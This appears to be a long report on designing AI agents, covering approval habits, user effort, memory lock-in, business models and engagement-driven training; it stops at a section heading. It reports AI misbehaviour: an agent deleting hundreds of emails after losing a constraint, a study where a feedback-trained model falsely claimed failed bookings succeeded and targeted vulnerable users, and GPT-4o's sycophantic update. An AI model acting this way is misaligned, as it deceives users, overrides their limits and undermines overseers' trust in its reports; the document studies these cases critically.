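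Moving from drafting to approval is a bigger change than it may seem. The user clicks a button either way, but people usually open a draft before they send it, whereas they can approve an action without reading it. The steps also need not apply to the whole mailbox at once. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents ask before taking actions that are expensive, irreversible or possibly against the user's wishes, and perhaps do the rest without asking, so that users don't get too many questions.

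*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing human checks gradually as an agent proves consistent and predictable. Establishing this takes a long record. Suppose a user has checked 60 email replies and found no mistakes. An agent that gets 5 per cent of replies wrong would still produce 60 good ones in a row about one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). At 40 replies a day, that agent would average two mistakes a day. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 clean replies. These figures hold only if future emails resemble past ones and the user would have noticed an error.

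### How approval habits change

In practice, users check an agent's individual actions less as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that users were moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, and advises against rules that require human approval of every action.

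This interpretation is reasonable, but Anthropic sells the agent, and other interpretations are possible. A turn without approval prompts gives the user more to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks. The sample covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that code is easier to test than most office work.

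Evidence from code review is less comforting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source software. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than earned trust alone, because a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would still inspect their code as closely. That reasoning is doubtful, since much of the point of trusting someone is being able to check their work less. To settle the matter, they would need to know whether the agents' code had improved, but they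 had no measure of its quality.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. These users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to them.

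In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested whether writing rules in advance better protects people from agent overreach. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. Some approved each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

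### How staging goes wrong

Carroll and Carrithers disabled functions because beginners got into trouble with them. A product can also withhold a feature to make people come back for it, since anticipation can itself be rewarding. For example, a padlocked "Send for me" button might unlock after seven consecutive days of use, regardless of the user's skill. Someone who already knows how to supervise an agent should be able to skip ahead.

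Permissions can also grow through a series of small requests. An agent that is allowed to read mail asks to label it, then to archive it, then to send routine replies. Each request adds little to what the user already allows, although the user might have refused if asked for everything on the first day. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. It works especially well with an "always allow" button, which can turn one click by a tired user into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and recommend that systems not treat it as a stable preference.

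Finally, people carry trust from easy tasks to hard ones. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier context to make room, and the agent lost the instruction. It then deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

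Over weeks of success, Yue had seen only how the agent behaved with a small inbox, where compaction never came up. Her safeguard was also only a sentence in the agent's context. If the mail account had denied the agent permission to delete, losing that sentence would not have caused that damage.

### One email agent, two versions

Suppose a freelance translator connects an agent to her email, and the maker stages its abilities over four weeks.

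| Week | Honest version | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent gets read-only access and suggests which emails need answers. A settings page lists everything it could do later, with known weaknesses. | The agent asks for full access "to save time later" but shows only summaries. A padlocked button promises "something new on Friday". |
| 2 | She turns on drafting. She could have done so on the first day. | Drafting appears as a prize for opening the app five days in a row. |
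| 3 | The agent sends appointment confirmations after she approves the recipient and text. | The agent asks about every trivial step until she clicks a bright "always allow" button, which also covers price quotes. |
| 4 | After showing her its record of corrections, the agent offers to send confirmations alone. It still asks about prices and new clients. | The agent sends everything. To return to drafts, she must disconnect her account and lose the notes it has made about her clients. |

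By the fourth week, both agents send email without asking and may save her the same amount of time. The manipulative one might even have better retention. But the honest agent lets her see the full list of its abilities and limits at any time and reverse each step, while the manipulative one lets her do neither.

Bansal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all of an agent's abilities in useful detail, so the test would be impossible to pass if taken literally. A list of permissions is much shorter. It needs to cover which accounts the agent can read, what it may change, send, delete or spend, and when it has to ask the user. Microsoft's *UX design for agents* already recommends that interaction grow gradually in complexity, that tools and skills stay transparent, and that users be able to view and control what agents do in the background.

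Revoking an agent's permission does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled from its developer platform were irreversible, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which the translator's agent does. Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it would give her a chance to catch a wrong price, if she was checking.

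## Uneven user effort: what the user does and what the agent does

People use agents largely to save effort, but checking an agent's work takes effort. Some designers want the agent to produce a large result from a short request, with nothing for the user to do in between. Others would leave the user a small task at a well-chosen point, because people value what they helped to make. The agent does most of the work in both designs. If a user asks for a flight to Paris, the first kind of agent books one, while the second offers three to choose from.

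### Why less effort means more use

One argument for asking as little as possible of users draws on the behaviour researcher BJ Fogg's model, in which people do something only if they want to, find it easy enough and get a prompt at the same moment. (A prompt here is a cue such as a button or notification, not the text someone types to an AI.) *End-of-2025 Reflections*, an essay by the start-up founder xiangjinyu (2025), applies the model to AI products as the formula B = M × A × P, or behaviour equals motivation times ability times prompt. It recommends lowering the effort of using them "to near zero".

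Motivation has no standard unit, so the multiplication only means that one missing factor stops the behaviour and that ease can make up for weak motivation. Suppose an employee can claim back $14 for a taxi, but the expenses form takes ten minutes, so she doesn't bother. If she can forward a photo of the receipt to an agent in ten seconds, she will probably claim the money, although she wants it no more than before. An agent that asks her on Friday whether she has any receipts also supplies the prompt.

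Verou, in *The economy of user effort*, compares effort to a currency that people spend to solve problems. They accept that a harder problem takes more effort, but feel cheated when a slightly harder one takes far more, as they would if adding ham to a pizza raised its price by 300 per cent. Verou calls this sharp increase in effort a usability cliff. An agent has one if it can book a flight for one person from a single sentence, but makes the user fill in a page of settings to book for two people leaving from different cities.

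The user's effort includes waiting for the agent and checking its work. Someone who can reorder their usual lunch in thirty seconds gains nothing from an agent that takes a minute and might get the order wrong. People also use an agent more when it takes less effort, whether or not the extra use is good for them. Ease can help the employee get her $14, but it can also lead a tired developer to send one more prompt at midnight.

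### The egg theory and the history of cake mix

Rex Woodbury, who invests in start-ups and writes the newsletter Digital Native, thinks a product can be too easy to use. His essay *The "Egg Theory" of AI Agents* takes its name from the story that cake mix sold badly until its makers had the cook add an egg. Woodbury would feel "lazy, guilty, even nervous" if an agent simply booked his flight to Paris, and would rather choose from three options. He suggests the agent could even ask whether he wants a window seat for $30 more when it already has his preference, because he thinks a little friction keeps users happy and improves retention. The essay gives no data for this claim and relies heavily on the cake mix story.

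Most of the cake story is wrong. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, American sales of cake mix doubled between 1947 and 1953, and growth stalled only later, with a rise of 5 per cent from 1956 to 1960. The psychologist Ernest Dichter did interview women for General Mills and advise leaving them something to do, such as adding the eggs. But fresh-egg mixes were much older than this advice. Grub Americana's *Cake Mix* traces them to P. Duff and Sons, a Pittsburgh molasses company that applied for a patent on one in June 1933. In the application, the company called dried egg "somewhat of a handicap from a psychological standpoint", arguing that people preferred fresh eggs. The passage Grub Americana quotes doesn't mention people wanting more to do.

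Fresh eggs also made better cakes, since mixes with dried egg tended to stick to the pan and taste too strongly of egg. General Mills and Pillsbury both came to dominate the market, although General Mills left the eggs out of its mixes and Pillsbury kept them in. Pillsbury's success suggests that having customers add eggs wasn't what saved cake mix.

The food historian Laura Shapiro agrees that baking from a box made women feel guilty, but in BackStory's *All In The Mix* she credits frosting with the recovery in cake-mix sales. Advertisers and magazines began to treat the cake as the least important part and the decoration as the baker's own creation. One magazine's Humpty-Dumpty cake took thirteen steps, not counting the baking. Shapiro acknowledges competing theories, and sales figures alone cannot show which is right. Still, frosting seems a better model for agent designers than the egg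 because it lets bakers decide how the cake will look.

### The IKEA effect

Experiments support the egg theory better than the cake example does. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) asked people to make simple things and then bid their own money for them. For the boxes and origami, the researchers drew a random price after each bid. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and took the item home, so people gained nothing by bidding less than the item was worth to them. For the Lego sets, the highest bidder won and paid their own bid.

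| Item | People in the experiment | Average bid by makers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who got a ready-built box |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Small Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same makers for a partner's set |
| IKEA storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps early |

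The origami makers bid nearly as much for their own crumpled frogs as the $0.27 outsiders bid for an expert's. The effect depended on ending up with a finished product. Among people in the Lego experiment who built their set and then took it apart, the gap between bids for their own set and for their partner's shrank to a statistically insignificant 14 cents.

The participants were mostly students bidding small sums. They also assembled nearly everything themselves, whereas Woodbury's traveller picks one flight out of three. Norton and colleagues did not test whether such a small contribution is enough to make people value the result more. Valuing it more also doesn't necessarily benefit the user. A traveller who overrates an itinerary because she helped to choose it may enjoy the trip more, but she may also keep paying for an agent that finds poor flights.

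### What counts as a contribution

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals they had retyped from an AI than of goals they had written themselves. In the experiment, 470 American adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while the others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection. The AI's goals scored higher on a standard checklist for clear, measurable goals, averaging 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70. But people's sense that the goals were theirs averaged 4.19 out of 7 in the AI group, against 6.22 among those who had written their own. Of the 332 who returned two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of the self-written group reported acting on at least two goals, compared with 46.6 per cent of the AI group.

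Users seem to feel more ownership of AI-written text when they think about its content. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story when they had written a longer prompt for it, often with more of the plot. In their *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), users who wanted to send a prompt shorter than 150 words had to hold down the button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote more and felt more ownership, but also more effort and frustration. In a second experiment, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts got longer again, but ownership did not rise further.

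These were stories and personal goals, which people have reason to want as their own. A goal is also useless unless the person acts on it. Once an invoice is paid, it needs no further commitment from the user, and few people care about feeling like the author of their expenses. For work like that, the better reason to involve the user is that they may know something the agent does not.

### Real control and the illusion of control

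Woodbury writes that people like "control, or at least the illusion of control". A maker interested only in retention might not care whether the control is real. *The Illusion of Control* reports two studies of settings for social media feeds, including a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had these controls, even if the controls only shuffled the posts. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

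A fake control deceives the user, and it does more damage in an agent than in a feed. A traveller who believes she has capped hotel prices at $150 has less reason to check the bill. If the cap does nothing and she ends up with a $400 room, she may assume she set it wrongly and not complain to the maker.

A control is real if a different answer would change what the agent does and the user has enough information and time to give that answer. Woodbury's window-seat question meets this test because he could say no, so it wastes a few seconds but misleads nobody. He also describes an agent that asks a business owner to approve the May invoices before it pays them, and he values the "comfort" this gives. Whether the owner has real control depends on what the screen shows. A button marked "Approve 43 invoices" gives the owner little to judge, but if the agent lists first the two invoices whose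 bank details have changed since April, the owner can stop a fraud. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of preview before any significant action, and Microsoft Design's *Principles for responsible agent design* advises adding friction at critical decisions.

A maker cannot tell from user satisfaction which kind of control it has built. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people build spreadsheets with two versions of an agent. One started work at once. The other asked clarifying questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could edit. It could not change the spreadsheet until the user clicked to proceed, so the user had real control. Participants preferred the planning version and made fewer refinements with it, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. Microsoft, where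 the researchers work, has since added the feature to Excel. Satisfaction surveys would look much the same for this planning mode and for the slider that shuffled posts.

### How effort builds attachment

A user's effort has a more lasting effect when the agent keeps a record of it. In Eyal's Hook model, the user's investment completes the loop, and with an agent that investment is often a correction. The investor Tunguz, in *AI Productivity Doesn't Mean What I Think*, describes a writing agent that saves every criticism of a draft to permanent files and consults them before the next essay. Tunguz reports that the same human effort then produced better work.

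An agent trained in this way serves its user better than a new one, which is a sound reason to stay. But the training also makes any rival look worse than it is, because the user compares the rival's first attempt with the hundredth attempt of an agent that knows them. Feelings may also make users reluctant to switch. Digital Native's *How Consumer Psychology Informs AI Product Design* describes an experiment in which people who had received a mug valued it more than people who had not, and suggests that an email agent becomes harder to give up as it learns its owner's style. Woodbury offers this as advice to product makers. Users would benefit from knowing how much of their reluctance to leave comes from better emails and how much from having trained the agent, but neither Woodbury nor Tunguz tries to separate the two.

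### Who holds the memory

Where the agent stores this investment determines how much of it the user can take away. If the notes sit in a company's database, users can see and export only what the company allows. OpenClaw keeps them as plain text files in a folder. As deadneurons describes it, one file holds the user's name, time zone, projects and dislikes, another holds long-term facts, and dated logs record past sessions. OpenClaw builds its search index from these files, so they remain the authoritative copy. If the agent has the wrong age for a user's child, the user can correct it in the file. Users can also copy the folder to another computer and continue there.

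Tunguz's agent also keeps local files, so the blogger's complaint that nobody can inspect any other agent's memory is overstated. Plain files also have drawbacks. Anyone who gets into the folder can read them, and a user who has never edited a configuration file may prefer to have a company handle the backups. The files are also easier to move to another computer than to another product, because a rival agent has to be able to use the notes and its model may interpret them differently. A note like "Prefers morning flights" should carry over, but two years of small corrections to the tone of someone's emails may not.

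### What it costs to leave a travel agent

Suppose a consultant takes ten trips a year and needs 45 minutes to book each one by hand. She signs up for an AI travel agent and spends 30 minutes connecting her calendar and entering her loyalty numbers and preferences. The first booking takes 25 minutes of her time, because she has to reject two overnight flights and a hotel room without a desk. The agent records her corrections. Each booking takes three minutes less than the last until the sixth, which takes ten minutes. Later bookings also take ten. Over the first year she spends 175 minutes, including set-up, instead of 450.

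Then a rival appears that would need only six minutes per trip once it had learned her habits. The example assumes that the rival charges the same, learns at the same speed and, if she can export her notes, interprets them without error.

| Minutes spent on switching | Without export | With export |
|---|---|---|
| Entering details and connecting accounts | 30 | 10 |
| Moving the notes and checking them | 0 | 10 |
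| Extra corrections on the first five trips | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 20 |

The rival saves her four minutes a trip. With an export, she makes up the time she spent switching after five trips, or half a year. Without one, she needs nineteen trips, or nearly two years, and she may reasonably decide not to bother. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the missing export adds $27.50 to the cost of leaving. The maker of her current agent could charge her that much more, or let the service get worse by an equivalent amount, before she had a reason to leave. In practice, the rival would misread some of the notes, so an export would save her less than this.

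### Easy entry and costly exit

Even without an export, the consultant is far better off than when she booked by hand. Low effort serves her well as long as she can easily judge the results and the agent still asks her about choices that only she can make. It would serve her less well if she delegated something that is valuable because she does it herself, such as deciding what she wants from the coming year.

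The trouble is that she knew about the 30 minutes of set-up when she signed up, but nobody showed her the other 45 minutes of work she would lose by leaving. She did that work one correction at a time, and each correction was worth making. If the maker offers no export, each correction makes it a little harder for her to leave, even if the product does not improve. A new user can check for this in the first week by asking for a copy of everything the agent has stored and trying to read it.

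## How business models and training reward engagement

How the maker of the consultant's travel agent charges her affects what it would lose if she left, and that partly determines whether it lets her export her notes. A company that takes a commission on each booking earns more when she travels more, while one that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same even if she never opens the app. Staff can act on these incentives when they choose which metrics to improve and which version to release. They can also train a model on users' approval or return visits, and the model may then learn tactics that nobody wrote.

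### The lifetime value of a subscriber

Subscription businesses often estimate lifetime value, the total profit they expect from a customer before the customer leaves. The simplest formula divides the monthly margin (the fee minus the cost of serving the customer) by the monthly churn (the share of customers who leave each month). If 10 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, so a margin of $16 a month gives a lifetime value of $160.

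The formula helps to check a common argument that AI companies have no reason to encourage heavy use. Every reply takes computing power, so a chatbot costs far more to run than a video feed, and a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for heavier use. The essay *The Design of Personality* (2025) attributes this argument to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, made a similar case to The Verge's Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He denied having any "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend in the product", because people use ChatGPT for free and subscribe if they like it.

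Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each session costs the maker $0.10 in computing. These figures and the variations below are invented.

| Sessions a month | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $16 | 10% | $160 |
| 100 | $10 | 5% | $200 |
| 100 | $10 | 8% | $125 |

The heavier user costs $6 a month more to serve. She is still worth more than the lighter user if she is half as likely to leave, but not if her churn is 8 per cent. The two are worth the same when her churn is 6.25 per cent. Whether extra use is profitable therefore depends on how much it lowers churn, not only on the cost of computing.

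The critic in the dialogue answers that computing keeps getting cheaper and that companies can change how they make money. If computing costs fall to $0.02 a session, the lighter user is worth $192 and the heavier user with 8 per cent churn is worth $225, so a drop in churn that was too small to pay for itself becomes profitable.

With agents, heavy use may cost the company more than it earns, since one request can set off hours of work. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected (Fortune, 2025). If a subscriber costs $5 a month more than she pays, the company loses $50 if she stays ten months and $100 if she stays twenty.

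Companies have accepted such losses anyway. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares low-cost AI subscriptions to the early years of Uber and DoorDash, when investors covered part of the price of each ride and delivery, and predicts that the AI subsidies will end the same way. A company that plans to raise prices later would want people to form the habit while subscriptions are cheap. The formula doesn't account for this motive because it applies today's margin to every future month.

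Makers may not calculate any of this very carefully. Altman recalled that OpenAI tested two prices for its first subscription, $20 and $42, and picked $20 because people thought $42 was a little too much.

### Four ways to charge

Under a flat subscription, an extra session can raise the maker's profit only by keeping the customer longer, while under a usage fee it adds profit immediately. If the maker charges $0.15 for a session that costs $0.10, a user with 40 sessions a month brings in $2 of monthly profit and a user with 100 brings in $5. At the same 10 per cent monthly churn, the lighter user brings in an average of $20 in profit before leaving and the heavier user $50. The figures are the same if an advertiser pays the $0.15 instead.

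| How the maker charges | Effect of an extra session on this month's profit | What might restrain the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Falls by the cost of computing | Heavy users can cost more than they pay |
| Usage fee | Rises by the mark-up | The customer sees the bill |
| Advertising | Rises if the ads earn more than the computing costs | Users may stop trusting the answers |
| Workplace licence | Falls by the cost of computing | The employer can decline to renew |

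The Decoder quoted Altman as saying that many customers had asked for usage fees, since a person might need $1,000 of computing in one month and very little in the next. He ruled out charging by the hour, which he associated with AOL.

Employers usually pay a fixed fee per employee for a workplace licence, so the person who pays for the agent is often not the person who uses it. A manager deciding whether to renew 500 licences will probably ask how many people use them. That gives the agent's maker a reason to want every employee active, including those whose work the agent barely helps. Scout is a workplace product, and its planners counted daily use among Microsoft's own staff.

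A good deal of office work, though, runs on products that OpenAI prices and designs for consumers. In February 2026, 28 per cent of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans, according to figures from the corporate card company Ramp that Axios cited.

### Advertising in chatbots and agents

Turley told Heath in August 2025 that the business had "no other angle" than subscriptions. In the same interview, he declined to rule out advertising, as long as it was "thoughtful and tasteful". TechRadar's *OpenAI won't rule out ads on ChatGPT* reported his remark about advertising.

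In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen that October (Cowen (2025), in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*), Altman argued that ads on a Google search depend on the search doing badly, because if it gave the best answer, nobody would need to buy a place above it. He thought that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' trust in ChatGPT. He expected OpenAI to try some kind of advertising, but did not see it as the company's biggest opportunity.

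OpenAI announced its first tests of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By June, Battelle was describing an OpenAI advertising platform that largely followed the model of Meta's Instagram. The ad tests came only five months after Turley described a simple subscription business, which supports the critic's second point in the dialogue. Ads can change the maker's incentives without distorting answers, because even a clearly labelled ad earns more when people come back and see it again.

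Ads suit agents less well, because someone who delegates a booking may never see a page where an ad could appear. Altman preferred a commission. ChatGPT would recommend the hotel it judged best, and OpenAI would take the same cut whichever hotel the user booked, so no hotel could pay to move up the list. But if the cut is a percentage, some bias towards expensive rooms remains, since a $300 room would earn twice as much commission as a $150 room. A commission also rewards purchases, which would give the company a reason to have a proactive agent suggest a weekend away to someone who had not been thinking of travelling.

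Cowen doubted that commissions could grow large, because people could use a clever agent to find a hotel and a cheaper agent to book it. Altman agreed that margins on such services would fall, and said that booking hotels was certainly not the way to make money from the world's smartest model.

### The numbers that staff try to improve

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It said that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and that ChatGPT's agent could book a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app.

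Return visits are a better measure than hours for a product like that, but they can also reflect dependence. The events manager who can no longer do her budgets by hand also comes back every working day. Whether people did what they came for would be more informative, but OpenAI did not explain how it measures this.

The fullest outside account of these choices is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that the tracking was controversial because colleagues who were used to impressing people with research demonstrations asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025,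 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric.

That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition from rivals. His message to staff linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That target is hard to reconcile with the August statement, because someone whose problem ChatGPT solves in one visit a week is a success by the statement's standard but adds little to the daily count.

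There is less public evidence about agents. Microsoft's planners for Scout reported strong engagement, as did OpenAI in its note on scheduled tasks. Neither gave figures for how many tasks the agent did correctly or how well people managed when it was unavailable.

### Training for engagement at Chai

A company can also build a metric into the system that chooses the replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this in its companion app, whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional people. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model by later standards, further trained on novels and other literature.

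Researchers trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would keep the user chatting. They labeled the training examples automatically, based on when each conversation ended. If a conversation ended after ten replies, for instance, the first eight could count as successes and the last two as failures. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw only the one that the model scored highest.

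The researchers then randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the scoring model. A scoring model trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51 per cent, and the best version lengthened it by 70 per cent. They also trained the scoring model on a different signal, whether users pressed the button for another reply. They compared each signal and a combination of the two in a thirty-day test on new users.

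| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3 per cent rise would take retention from, say, 10 per cent of users to about 13 per cent. The second row is directly relevant to the lifetime-value example. Avoiding replies that users would reject hardly lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept users talking. A maker that charges a flat fee would much prefer this result, because users stay longer and cost little more to serve.

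This gives some support to the view that a maker can pursue return visits without prolonging use. But combining the two signals retained the most users, and Irvine and colleagues did not report whether anyone was better off for staying. Chai is also a companion app, so the same signals might work differently in an agent.

Computing costs also limited how far the researchers pursued engagement in the experiment. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent but took four times as much computing, and the researchers stayed with four. An artificial delay of one second shortened the average conversation by 3 per cent.

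### Manipulation learned from simulated approval

Chai's scoring model chose among replies its chatbot could already write. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained a chatbot directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely.

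In one of their four scenarios, which resembles an agent's work, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the tool and tends to give negative feedback when told about the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the other scenarios, it learned to encourage drug use or theft, to leave out the risks of a harmful choice, and to agree strongly with extreme political opinions.

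In a therapy-like scenario, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users likely to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to treat the rest properly. In a simplified count of 100 users, 98 approve if the model gives everyone sound advice, two approve if it encourages everyone's worst impulses, and all 100 approve if it can tell the groups apart and treat them differently. Average approval is then two points higher than when everyone gets sound advice, which a company looking only at averages could easily take for a small improvement.

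The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying about completed bookings but talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

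The researchers used simulated users and first assumed in all four scenarios that every user gave feedback a model could exploit. They relaxed this assumption only for the therapy scenario. The conversations had only one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten steps, so the experiment does not show a model learning to bring people back over weeks. But the same harms appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times as large. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period in which Wen and colleagues tested real people and found that training on human approval could teach models to mislead evaluators about facts and code.

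Companies often pay people to rate a model's replies. The model usually has no information about each rater, but it may have a lot about a user. An agent's notes could include which of two Annas a user means, along with evidence that the user likes praise and rarely checks receipts. Memory therefore makes user feedback a riskier training signal for an agent than for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh.

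### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The model's training and decisions by OpenAI staff had both contributed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish how much weight each signal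 received, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Before the release, engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful on some users in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The winner was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validate the user.

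OpenAI did not test for flattery before launches, so it had to weigh good results on other tests against the impressions of a few specialists. It relied on the test results, but later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such problems even when A/B tests looked good.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. Many users complained immediately, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also had problems. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going back further, however, would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding.

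In both this episode and the experiment by Williams and colleagues, approval served as a reward and the model became more agreeable. The episode does not confirm the experiment's most worrying result, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users. OpenAI also did not say that it trained the model on return visits. In the published accounts, return visits mattered later, when staff chose between versions of the model.

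### Competition and business buyers

An A/B test suggested that users would like HH, but they forced it out in a few days. This gives some support to the view that competition will protect users. A social network can keep dissatisfied members because their friends are there, whereas someone who dislikes an agent can try a rival on the same task the next day, so an agent that wastes its user's time ought to lose to one that finishes quickly. Companies also compete over business models. According to StationLM's summary of an interview with Altman, Anthropic ran advertisements attacking OpenAI's plans for ads.

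Stored memory weakens this argument because it makes trying a rival harder. Users also do not always reward the product that treats them best. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users missed the old model so much that the company brought it back, even though Turley told Heath that usage was growing. Two months later, Turley complained in his Code Orange message that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. Competition probably pushes makers towards whatever users can notice and compare, which is mostly the result for a spreadsheet but may be warmth or praise for a conversation.

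Business buyers have more reason to look at results, and many are watching their bills. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman described cost as the second most common concern he heard from customers. Providers usually bill businesses by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, so customers save money when an agent finishes the job with fewer tokens. A shortage of computing power can give the provider a reason to want fewer tokens used, too. If OpenAI cannot serve everyone who wants to pay, a pointless session takes up capacity it could have sold for useful work.

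Some employers reward token use itself. Axios describes a culture of "tokenmaxxing", in which companies keep internal leaderboards of how many tokens their employees use. An employee could climb such a leaderboard by having an agent redo finished work, and the provider would earn more.

Paying for completed tasks would remove that reward only if the buyer can check what the agent completed. In the booking experiment, the model earned approval from people who could not see that the booking had failed. A company that pays per booking should therefore count the airline's confirmations, not thumbs-up ratings.

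## Conversational tactics that prolong use or win agreement

Counting an airline's confirmations will detect a booking that never happened, but it doesn't measure how the agent talked to the customer. A model can keep someone in a conversation, or win their approval, with a single sentence. The best measurements of such sentences come from studies of chatbots, and the most detailed cover companion apps' replies when users say goodbye.

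### Six ways to answer a goodbye

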